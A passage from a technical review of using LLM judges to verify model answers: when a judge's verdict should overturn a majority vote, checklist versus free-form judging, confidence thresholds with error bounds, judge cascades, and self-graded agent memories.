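If the stronger judge made no difference, results this lopsided would have a probability of at most about one in ten million on each benchmark. The generator's losses are also unlikely to be due to chance on GSM8K (p = 0.000007) and MATH-500 (p = 0.017), but the loss on JEEBench could be (p = 0.078). These tests treat every attempt as independent, although each source problem appears up to six times, in two versions and with up to three generators. When the researchers resampled whole source problems, they reached the same conclusions.

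The researchers chose the judge and the rule on 60 of the GSM8K problem pairs. Before testing on the rest, they set a minimum required gain of three points. On those pairs, the stronger judge raised accuracy from 88.8% to 94.1%, while the generator, used as the judge, lowered it to 85.1%. MATH-500 served as a replication. JEEBench is weaker evidence because it had shaped an earlier version of the system.

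Self-evaluation does not always reduce accuracy. When Agrawal and colleagues showed the generator all four samples and asked it to pick the most consistent one, accuracy did not change significantly on any benchmark. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about videos. Qwen3.5-27B processed each video again and chose among eight of its own answers, and its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the majority vote.

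### When a verdict should overturn a vote

The number of samples that agree on an answer is also evidence of whether it is correct. In the GSM8K development data, an answer was right 77.8% of the time if three of the four samples gave it, 51.1% if two did and 9.7% if only one did. Replacing an answer that three samples gave with one that only one sample gave makes sense only if the judge's approval is strong enough evidence to outweigh that difference.

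Approval multiplies the challenger's prior odds by the judge's likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Agrawal and colleagues require the result to exceed the majority answer's prior odds, which gives the condition

likelihood ratio > (majority's prior odds) / (challenger's prior odds).

In a 3–1 split, the majority's odds are 0.778 / 0.222, or about 3.5, and the challenger's are 0.097 / 0.903, or about 0.107. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed about 32 to promote the challenger. In a 2–1–1 split, a ratio above 9.7 is enough to promote a one-vote answer, and in a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

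The condition is stricter than necessary. A ratio of 32 raises the challenger's chance of being right to about 78%, the majority answer's original chance. But only one of them can be right, so evidence for the challenger also lowers the majority answer's chance, and the two become equally likely at a ratio of 77.8 / 9.7, or about 8. This assumes that the judge's chance of approving the challenger depends only on whether the challenger is right. By the same reasoning, the threshold for a 2–1–1 split drops from 9.7 to about 5.3.

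The generator's approval falls far short of either version. These rates cover only problems on which the samples disagreed:

| Benchmark | Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Generator | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 | 44.8% |
| GSM8K | Stronger model | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 | 96.1% |
| MATH-500 | Generator | 56.3% | 43.3% | 1.3 | 20.7% |
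| MATH-500 | Stronger model | 60.8% | 5.2% | 11.8 | 70.3% |
| JEEBench | Generator | 44.6% | 42.5% | 1.1 | 14.3% |
| JEEBench | Stronger model | 25.0% | 0.5% | 48.9 | 88.6% |

The two judges differ mainly in how many wrong solutions they accept. They accepted similar shares of the correct solutions on MATH-500, and the generator accepted more of them on JEEBench. But the generator also accepted more than 40% of the wrong solutions on both benchmarks. Even if it approves the challenger and rejects the majority solution, the combined ratio is at most 2.3, so its verdict is too weak to overturn any untied vote.

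The system's decision rule did not apply this condition. It replaced the majority answer whenever a different solution was the only one to pass, even if three samples had agreed on the majority answer. As a result, a nearly uninformative judge caused 57 correct answers on GSM8K to be replaced with wrong ones. A rule that used the generator's verdict only to settle ties would probably have done less harm, but it could not have improved accuracy much.

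The stronger judge seldom had to meet the strictest threshold. Of the 169 votes it overturned across the three benchmarks, 142 had splits weaker than 3–1. The other 27 produced 22 fixes and three breaks. Under the stricter condition, some of these 27 should not have helped. For example, the threshold for a 3–1 split calculated from MATH-500's own answers was 27.9, well above the judge's 11.8, yet all five overturned 3–1 votes on that benchmark were fixes. Five cases are weak evidence, but they fit the lower threshold better.

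### A model that quotes the condition and misreads it

The generator's verdicts were weak even though it noticed the relevant part of the problem. In one altered GSM8K problem, Sara is paid only for mowings after the first four. The trap solution multiplies $4 by the total number of mowings, *x*, which includes the first four. As judge, the generator quoted the sentence that sets this condition accurately, but then marked 4*x* as matching it and approved the solution.

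Agrawal and colleagues examined 41 of the generator's checks on altered problems in which the original method no longer worked. In 83% of them, the generator discussed the changed condition but still approved a solution that misused it. Requiring a quotation directed the generator to the right sentence but did not help it interpret that sentence any better than when it had solved the problem.

A reader could easily mistake the accurate quotation in such a check for a sign of careful work. If a store keeps the judge's reasons with its verdicts, the reasons need testing too.

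### Free-form judging beat the checklist

Agrawal and colleagues set out to test the checklist and found that it lowered the stronger judge's accuracy. In a comparison added after the main test, gpt-oss-120b received the same solutions with the vote counts still hidden. It reasoned in its own words, then named the solution it judged correct, or none.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with checklist | Accuracy with free-form judging | Extra tokens, checklist | Extra tokens, free-form |
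|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 94.1% | 43.6% | 20.7% |
| MATH-500 | 62.3% | 66.0% | 82.9% | 48.7% |
| JEEBench | 27.5% | 36.7% | 100.3% | 68.5% |

The small gap on GSM8K comes from only seven problems, but the larger gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. On MATH-500, free-form judging fixed 40 more answers than the checklist did, but it also changed five correct answers to wrong ones, compared with one for the checklist.

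The checklist did worse than free-form judging because it often approved none of the solutions. This happened on 72 disputed attempts on GSM8K, 379 on MATH-500 and 612 on JEEBench. When the checklist approved exactly one solution, free-form judging nearly always chose the same one. Allowing solutions to pass with a flagged line changed nothing, so the strictness came from the judge's verdicts rather than the decision rule. Longer solutions did not explain the strictness, and Agrawal and colleagues could not find its cause.

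The required output format may be one cause. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking open models for structured output often lowers their accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost an average of 5.8 points on three reasoning benchmarks. Letting a model reason freely before it formats the answer recovered most of the loss. However, gpt-oss-120b already reasons before it replies, and the free-form prompt also required a few tags, so format is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

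The content of the checks is a more likely explanation. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges of written reports passed 96% to 98% of correct reports whether six hand-written checks were presented as a list or as a paragraph. When a model wrote the checks, judges passed only 21% of correct reports with four checks and 2% with eight. The maths checklist was similar in that the judge had to come up with the relevant facts and conditions for each solution, and a single objection was enough to fail it. In Blocksworld, where writing out each check had helped, the problem supplied the list of rules.

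Free-form judging, in which the judge has no checks to follow, can miss omissions. In the tests on written reports, free-form judges passed every correct report, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also passed every report that left out a finding, because the prompt did not include an instruction to check for completeness. This was not a problem for maths answers. When a free-form judge named a solution, it was right 96.5% of the time on GSM8K, 89.6% on MATH-500 and 98.1% on JEEBench.

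### Stronger, or just different?

In their title, Agrawal and colleagues credit the judge's strength, but gpt-oss-120b also came from a different developer than the generators and had been trained in reasoning. Either difference, like its size (117 billion parameters, against 4 to 12 billion for the generators), could have lowered its false positive rate. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept fewer wrong solutions when their own solutions look less like the generator's, so some of the gain may come from the judge's dissimilarity to the generator. Separating this effect from that of strength would require testing a dissimilar judge as capable as the generator and a larger judge from the generator's own family. Agrawal and colleagues tested neither.

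Other evidence suggests that a judge can be useful without being stronger than the generator. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge database queries written by GPT-4.1-mini, which was better at the task. The judge's scores were better than agreement among the generator's samples at predicting which queries were correct, although by a smaller margin than with a weaker generator.

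The same strong judge can also lower accuracy. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, asked gpt-oss-120b to choose among the five most common answers from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Compared with the majority vote, this raised accuracy by 4.9 points on their test problems but lowered it by 1.1 points on their development problems.

A second concern is that gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge, helped select the problems. An altered problem entered the test only if two models, one of them gpt-oss-120b, had solved it and reached the expected answer, so the judge was known to be able to solve every altered problem. This selection does not explain the result, because the original problems were not filtered this way and the stronger judge still gained 3.8 points on the GSM8K originals, 6.7 on MATH-500 and 2.8 on JEEBench, with one break in total. Free-form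 judging gained 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points, respectively.

### Could the judge simply have solved the problems?

Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b solves the original problems by itself. If it gets more of them right that way than by choosing among a weaker model's answers, an owner who only wants correct answers should have it solve the problems directly.

On JEEBench, gpt-oss-120b would almost certainly do better by answering the questions itself than by judging the small generators' answers. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, report that it answered 84.2% of the benchmark's maths questions correctly. As a free-form judge on the original questions in Agrawal and colleagues' study, it reached 36.8%. Even a judge that always chose a correct answer when there was one would have reached only 41.5%, because the small generators seldom produced the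 right answer. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, but these differences could hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points. The model's results on harder competition maths suggest that it would also do better on MATH-500. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it scored 80.0% on the 2025 AIME, a US maths competition, at the medium reasoning effort that Agrawal and colleagues used.

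Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, ran this missing comparison on 48 pairs of open models. One model read the other's full solution and either kept the answer or corrected it. When the stronger model reviewed the weaker one's work, the result beat the stronger model working alone in only one of the 48 pairs and was 3.1 points worse on average. For example, review by Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in maths by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B alone scored 6.4 points higher than the reviewed answers.

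The reviewers did worse because the solution they were checking influenced their reasoning. One problem asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 on its own. As reviewer, it correctly wrote that the primes go up to 31, but then copied the list that ended at 29 and agreed that the answer was 10. Across all pairs, when only the stronger model could solve a problem alone, its review reached the right answer 40% of the time.

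In review, the stronger model sees only one solution and rewrites the answer. Having both models answer independently and then picking one of the answers was 4.2 points more accurate with the same number of model calls. A judge may therefore be less likely to accept a wrong solution if it also sees a competing one, or if it has first worked out its own answer in a separate call.

A judge choosing among a generator's answers can score higher than both the majority vote and the judge answering alone. *Selecting or Solving?* compared all three on questions about videos. On the Video-Holmes benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.0% when choosing among Qwen3.5-27B's answers, compared with 58.9% for their majority vote and 54.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The judge received only half as many frames as the generator, so the answers may have included details missing from its own frames. On TempCompass, another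 video benchmark, a different strong judge beat the vote by 7.9 points but would have scored 1.1 points higher by answering the questions itself.

A store of solutions is not harmed if the judge is also good at solving the problems. The missing comparison matters for deciding whether to run the generator, which depends on cost. Judging can cost less than solving, as Zhou and colleagues found with GPT-4o, but when the generator is usually wrong, as on JEEBench, the judge has few correct solutions to approve.

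### Answers that nobody checks

The check for disagreement saves money by skipping 74% of the attempts on GSM8K. It relies on four matching answers probably being right, an assumption that is less safe for harder problems. The table shows how often the final answer was right after each outcome with the stronger judge and the checklist. The number of attempts is in brackets.

| Outcome | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
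|---|---|---|---|
| All samples agreed, no check | 98.0% (867) | 96.0% (375) | 53.8% (78) |
| One solution passed | 96.1% (231) | 89.3% (187) | 92.0% (75) |
| Several solutions passed | none | 44.1% (34) | 0% (2) |
| No solution passed, majority kept | 30.6% (72) | 17.4% (379) | 16.5% (612) |

On JEEBench, 46.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The judge could not have improved the system's accuracy on these questions, since the samples contained no alternative to choose. A judge deciding what to store can also reject the answer.

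Agreement fails in this way because the samples come from one model and can all repeat the same error. A more capable generator makes fewer such errors. With three generators of 24 to 72 billion parameters, only one of 1,082 unanimous GSM8K answers was wrong. But the errors that remain can be just as consistent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that when leading models miss a question on the US law school admission test, they typically give the same wrong answer in all five samples. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered a small model's accuracy on more than half of the hard science questions tested, and that the level of agreement did not indicate which ones.

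The rule of keeping the majority answer when nothing passes is also unsuitable for a store, because these answers were right less than a third of the time on every benchmark and a store can leave them out. The rule makes sense for a system that has to answer now, since the majority is still the best guess available.

If an owner stores the unanimous answers and those for which exactly one solution passed, about 98% of the stored answers would be right on GSM8K, 94% on MATH-500 and 73% on JEEBench, by the figures in the table. Leaving out the unanimous answers on JEEBench raises this to 92% but cuts the store from 153 answers to 75. Sending the unanimous answers to the judge instead might save the correct ones, but on GSM8K, judging every attempt would raise the extra tokens from 44% to 168% of the tokens used for sampling. Agrawal and colleagues measured the judge's error rates only where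 the samples disagreed, so it is unknown how many wrong unanimous answers the judge would catch.

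## Setting a confidence threshold for acceptance

Many judges can give a confidence score as well as a verdict, so the owner of a store can set a minimum score for a solution to count as trusted. Raising this threshold usually lets in fewer wrong solutions but also rejects more correct ones. Evaluating a threshold requires both coverage, which is the share of solutions that the gate accepts, and the error rate among accepted solutions, which is one minus precision. Both are needed because a gate can reach a very low error rate by accepting hardly any solutions.

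### From a score to a limit on errors

To set a threshold, the owner needs a sample of solutions labelled correct or wrong. The judge scores each solution, then the owner picks a threshold and counts the wrong solutions that score above it. Since this is only a sample, the owner must then estimate how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

Suppose the gate accepts 300 labelled solutions and all of them are correct. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. Only accepted solutions count, so a gate that accepts 60% of solutions needs about 500 labelled solutions to yield 300 accepted ones.

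The calculation assumes that the owner chose the threshold before looking at the labels. If the owner tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, some of its success is probably luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how often this fails on pairs of chatbot replies, where the judge picks the better reply and people's choices serve as ground truth. They wanted the judge, GPT-4, to agree with people at least 85% of the time, and picked the lowest threshold that achieved this on 500 labelled pairs. In 46% of 1,000 random splits of the data, agreement on new pairs was below 85%.

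Jung and colleagues' method starts at the strictest threshold and computes an upper bound on the error rate there. It then lowers the threshold in small steps until the bound exceeds the limit, and keeps the last threshold that passed. Fixing the order in advance and stopping at the first failure removes the advantage of picking a lucky threshold. They set the method to succeed at least 90% of the time, and it succeeded in 91% of the splits.

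Another remedy is to list the acceptance rules in advance and divide the permitted 5% risk of a false guarantee among them. With 23 rules, each gets a risk of about 0.2%. To support an error limit of 1%, a rule then needs 611 accepted examples without an error, compared with 299 if it were the only rule.

### A gate built from several checks

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list of 23 rules in a gate called PriceCheck. Five versions of one 8-billion-parameter model answered the MATH-500 problems. They were already right about 96% of the time in the main tests, so the gate had to find 99 wrong answers among 2,326.

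The gate uses three kinds of check, none of which needs an answer key when it runs. In the first, a model solves the problem from scratch, and the gate compares its answer with the proposed one. In the second, one model reads the problem and the proposed answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, and another model tries to recover the answer from that reasoning. The third measures the generator's confidence, using either the probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct or the average probability of the tokens in its solution.

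Each check is described by its true positive rate, its false positive rate and the resources needed to run it. The two rates determine the likelihood ratios in the table.

| Check | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Tokens written per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh solution, 8B model | 80.2% | 9.0% | 8.9 | 5,384 |
| Fresh solution, 1.7B model | 79.5% | 10.6% | 7.5 | 4,801 |
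| Working backwards, 8B model | 70.1% | 10.8% | 6.5 | 1,034 |
| Working backwards, 1.7B model | 63.9% | 12.5% | 5.1 | 1,034 |
| Generator's token probabilities | 61.9% | 30.3% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Generator's probability of "yes" | 72.5% | 54.5% | 1.3 | 0 |

PriceCheck then takes three steps:

1. It estimates the prices from 100 labelled answers, chosen so that at least eight are wrong.
2. It uses the prices to predict the coverage and cost of rules that combine checks, such as "accept if three fresh solutions all agree".
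3. It tests a fixed list of rules on a larger labelled set and, among those that pass, selects the one with the highest coverage.

The third step is necessary because the predictions are good for coverage but less reliable for errors. Checks on the same problem are correlated because the 8B model solves some problems every time and repeats the same mistake on others. If the checks were independent, three fresh solutions would all agree with 52% of correct answers and 0.07% of wrong ones. They actually agreed with 75% and 3%.

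The next table shows how four of the rules performed on the whole set.

| Rule, using fresh solutions from the 8B model | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agrees | 76.4% | 12 | 5,384 |
| Two agree before three disagree | 79.8% | 10 | 13,427 |
| Three out of three agree | 71.6% | 3 | 16,152 |
| Four out of four agree | 69.6% | 0 | 21,536 |

The three-out-of-three rule rejected 661 answers, of which 565 were correct, an acceptable loss for a store. A rule that starts with the 1.7B model and uses the 8B model only when the first votes are split accepted 77.3% of answers, seven of them wrong. It needed an estimated 30% less computing time than the second rule in the table.

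Lee and colleagues split the data into calibration and test sets in 15 ways, five holding out a generator and ten holding out problems. With an error limit of 1.5%, PriceCheck accepted an average of 76.1% of the test answers, and the error rate stayed below the limit in every split. Under the same procedure, an 8B model prompted as a judge accepted at most 71.9%, and a model trained to score reasoning steps accepted 66.6%. The generator's own confidence never passed at any limit they tried. At a limit of 0.75%, PriceCheck's lead over the prompted judge grew to 37 percentage points.

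At an error limit of 0.5%, PriceCheck passed only in the five splits that held out a generator. It could not have passed in the other ten, however good its checks were, because those splits had fewer than 1,170 calibration answers. A list of 23 rules needs 1,224 accepted answers without an error to support a 0.5% limit.

### When the limit stops holding

The guarantee requires each labelled answer to be an independent draw from the kind of work the gate will later check. PriceCheck's data did not quite satisfy this, because the five generators attempted the same problems and tended to fail on the same ones. Counting problems instead of answers raised the upper bound for the two-before-three rule from 0.91% to 1.64%, which is above the 1.5% limit. When Lee and colleagues kept only one calibration answer per problem, no rule passed at 1.5% in any of 300 trials. The low error rates on the test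 answers still stand, but the formal guarantee is weaker than it would be with the same number of independent answers. An agent's store has the same problem when tasks recur, because 300 attempts at 60 tasks are not 300 independent examples.

The list of rules must also be independent of the labels used to test it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with separate sets of problems for choosing the list, testing it and measuring the results. PriceCheck then passed at the 1.5% limit in 10 of 20 repeats.

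A change in the tasks can do more damage. A fresh solution from the 8B model agreed with 9.0% of wrong answers on MATH-500, 23.3% on GSM8K, and 43.5% on Minerva, a maths benchmark where only 62.5% of the answers were right. By the precision formula, if an answer is accepted whenever one fresh solution agrees with it, about 0.5% of accepted answers are wrong on MATH-500 and about 24% on Minerva. With the check's MATH-500 rates, the Minerva figure would have been about 6%, so adjusting only for the lower share of correct answers would greatly underestimate the error rate.

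A new generator can have the same effect, since Zhou and colleagues found that judges missed more errors from stronger generators. But when Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on replies from one group of chatbots and tested them on another, the thresholds still met the agreement target in more than 90% of runs. Both groups were mixtures of models from the same period, so the test is weaker evidence about a single generator that improves sharply.

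The owner can detect such changes by having people label a random sample of newly accepted solutions, including those with the highest scores. Even a valid limit on the error rate applies only to the average over accepted solutions. If 1% of stored solutions are wrong but those solutions apply to the most common tasks, far more than 1% of reuses will go wrong.

### Comparing the scores

A score is useful for a gate if correct solutions tend to score higher than wrong ones, especially among the highest scores. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several scores on 10,705 answers from a 2-billion-parameter model, almost all to questions about a given passage. The model was right 81% of the time.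 The last column shows results on six datasets not used in training, with the threshold chosen again for each score.

| Score | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Classifier reading only the text | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
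| Separate model built to give probabilities | 0.74 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| The same model prompted as a judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two scores had an advantage because their classifiers were trained on about 75,000 labelled answers. The judge was the same small model that wrote the answers, so a stronger judge might have done much better. Even so, the table shows that AUROC is a poor guide to how a score performs at a strict threshold. Token probabilities and the text classifier tie on AUROC, but their coverage at 95% accuracy differs by seven points, and both have far lower coverage than the internal classifier.

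Stated confidence did badly partly because it took only eight different values. It still looked well calibrated, meaning its percentages roughly matched how often the answers were right. A model that reports 81% confidence in every answer and is right 81% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling can fix poor calibration, and it cut the internal classifier's average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. But it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, which is also why rescaling self-assigned scores cannot fix a memory built on them.

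Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost points. The three measures barely correlated. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 87% of cases, yet passed on more than a quarter of those questions.

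Agreement among ten sampled answers separated right from wrong about twice as well as the stated phrases did, and somewhat better than a classifier that used the model's internal state. The disagreement check used by Agrawal and colleagues relies on the same kind of evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a 2026 comparison using GPT-4.1 mini, found that agreement correlated best with correctness on graduate-level science, but stated confidence gave the better trade-off between errors and coverage. The differences were uncertain because the test had only 50 questions, and neither score was reliable enough to use alone on these hard questions.

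### Reading the judge from the inside

A judge's "yes" or "no" may leave out some of the information the model has about whether an answer is correct. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested this by taking two scores from each judgment. One was the probability the judge gave to "yes". The other came from a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict correctness from the model's internal activations just before its verdict. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judged their own answers to GSM8K and MATH problems.

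The researchers sent the 5% of answers with the lowest scores for review and counted the errors among them. The probe caught a larger share of the errors than the judge's "yes" probability for every model on both benchmarks, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The largest difference was for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, where about 80 of 1,319 answers were wrong. Reviewing 66 answers caught about 39 of these errors with the probe and 21 with the "yes" probability. With the probe, about 3.3% of the unreviewed answers were still wrong.

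A probe trained on one set of problems was less accurate on the other in all six tests, and in five of them it did worse than the plain "yes" probability. Numerical precision and the permitted answer length also differed between the two sets, so the cause is unclear. A probe can help an owner who has enough labels for the current tasks, but the owner will need new labels when the set-up changes. The probe also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies selling models through an online service rarely provide.

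### How overconfident models are

Agents often rate their own work far too highly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent running on the same model then read each repair, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
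|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC values are a bigger problem for a gate than the high averages. A gate with a threshold of 70% would have accepted 72% of the failed repairs. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate lowered that share to 45%. One failed repair added a field to the list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave this repair an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-finding reviewer found that a later step would drop the field and gave the repair a 25% chance.

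For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs almost equally, so a stricter threshold would have had about the same effect. The other two models separated good from bad repairs slightly better, but with 100 tasks this could be due to chance.

Newer models are not reliably better at stating confidence that matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each stated an average confidence of about 98% on a chart-reading quiz, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six leading models, stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether an answer was correct, though the task, guessing a writer's age, was unusual. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*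 (2025), every model stayed overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

A record of past results can help a model predict how a judge will grade its answer. In *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), models made this prediction before writing the answer. Small models typically did no better than guessing, but their predictions usually improved greatly when the prompt included a report card with the grade they most often received on each type of question.

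### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A gate can send solutions that fall below the threshold to a better judge instead of rejecting them. Jung and colleagues showed how to do this while keeping the guarantee. They set the first judge's threshold as before, then set each later judge's threshold using only the labelled cases that all earlier judges declined. They split the permitted risk of a false guarantee among the judges. If each judge's error rate stays within the limit, so does the error rate for all accepted cases, because it is a weighted average of the judges' rates.

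On the chatbot replies, the cascade ran from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs while meeting the 85% target for agreement with people, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time, so most of the improvement came from leaving out doubtful pairs. Each judge imitated five human annotators, and the system used the level of agreement among them as its measure of confidence. This made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With a single imitated annotator, the cost fell to 66% of GPT-4's, and the cascade still gave a verdict on 61% of the pairs.

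With stricter error limits, the smallest judge can decide fewer cases. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) used a cascade of judges with 8, 70 and about 120 billion parameters. At a target of 70% agreement with people, the cascade covered 93% of cases, and the smallest judge handled over half of them. As the target rose, more cases went to the larger judges and total coverage fell. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives doubtful cases a second kind of evaluation instead of sending them to a larger model, which raised coverage while keeping errors within the limit.

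Recent models make the savings larger. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) paired GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities and costs 277 times less. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the cascade sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of harder problems, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. It matched GPT-6's accuracy but cut the cost by only a quarter.

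For those new problems, the researchers set the thresholds with 100 labels per set, using a cautious bound instead of the observed accuracy. In their earlier data, using the bound had cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. This takes far less labelling than PriceCheck, but it protects against a much larger loss.

Escalation cannot help when the cheap judge is confidently wrong, because the stronger judge never sees the case. JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, which matters for stored solutions because strong generators tend to make their mistakes in polished work. Even when a case is escalated, the stronger judge may make the same error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap and expensive judges were often wrong on the same cases. On one of its test sets, the best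 cascade sent 98.5% of the cases to Gemini 3.1 Pro and did only as well as Gemini alone.

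## A memory of self-graded answers that stronger judges could not repair

A stronger judge clearly improved small models' answers to maths problems, but stronger judges did little to improve a memory of facts. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions, grade their own answers without an answer key, and store the answers with their grades. Other judges then looked for mistakes among the answers the models had approved. A judge that read retrieved evidence found nearly all the mistakes, while a much stronger model helped only slightly.

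### What the models approved

Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. GPT-5.4, a leading model of early 2026, still approved 41% of its factual mistakes. These false positive rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers checked the three sets of answers in different ways.

The researchers tested repairs on 300 of Haiku's answers, from three runs of 100. Haiku had approved 144 of them, but only 15 of those, about one in ten, were correct. The correlations in the paper fit a total of 16 correct answers among the 300, so Haiku had approved nearly every correct answer. It must also have approved at least 45% of the wrong ones, well above the 31% reported earlier in the paper, so the two figures seem to describe different sets of answers.

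### Why rescaling the grades fails

Rescaling the grades, for example by lowering all of them, would be the easiest repair, but it cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same grade. If both have a grade of 0.9, a formula that uses only the grade must give them the same new grade.

Asadolahi and colleagues confirmed this on a smaller memory of 50 answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. A random correct answer outranked a random wrong one only 41% of the time, and none of the ten highest-graded answers was correct. Five kinds of rescaling changed neither figure because they kept the answers in the same order. A formula fitted to the correct answers raised the 41% to 59%, exactly what reversing the ranking would achieve.

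### Two tests for a judge

A useful judge must therefore add information about each answer, and Asadolahi and colleagues propose two tests for this. The judge's scores must correlate with whether the answers are correct, and its errors must not correlate with the self-grader's.

The researchers measured both properties as correlations. A judge's scores should correlate with the truth at close to 1, and its errors should correlate with the self-grader's at close to 0. Each judge could lower the grade of an approved answer but could not rewrite the answer. The correlation between the stored grades and the truth started at 0.22, and the last column shows how much each judge's changes raised it.

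| Judge | Correlation with truth | Correlation with self-grader's errors | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, checking agreement among new answers | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Haiku, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
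| Judge with retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |
| Perfect labels | 1.00 | none | +0.75 |

Only the judge with retrieved evidence passed both tests. It demoted 123 answers, all of them wrong, which left 21 trusted answers, 15 of them correct. Precision rose from 10% to 71%. Demoting 123 answers at random made the memory worse, because it removed about 13 of the 15 correct ones. GPT-5.4's improvement of 0.10 is much smaller. A judge could achieve it by demoting 50 wrong answers and no correct ones, which would raise precision only to 16%.

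### Independent errors or fewer errors?

The two tests overlap, since a judge that is hardly ever wrong has few errors to share. Asadolahi and colleagues call the second test a necessary condition and support it with a proof. It concerns corrections that move each grade part of the way towards the judge's score. Let β be the average rise in the judge's error for each unit rise in the self-grader's error. If β is below 1, the best correction removes this share of the variance in the self-grader's errors:

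(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + *r*),

where *r* is the variance of the rest of the judge's error, divided by the variance of the self-grader's errors. If β is 1 or more, every such correction makes the grades worse or at best leaves them no better.

This rules out a judge that fully reproduces the self-grader's errors, but not one that shares some of them. If a judge's errors vary as much as the self-grader's, the best correction removes 34.5% of the variance in the self-grader's errors at GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.31, and 47.5% at the retrieval judge's 0.05. If the retrieval judge's errors were typically half as large, the correction would remove 79%. The retrieval judge's advantage may therefore come more from making fewer errors than from making different ones.

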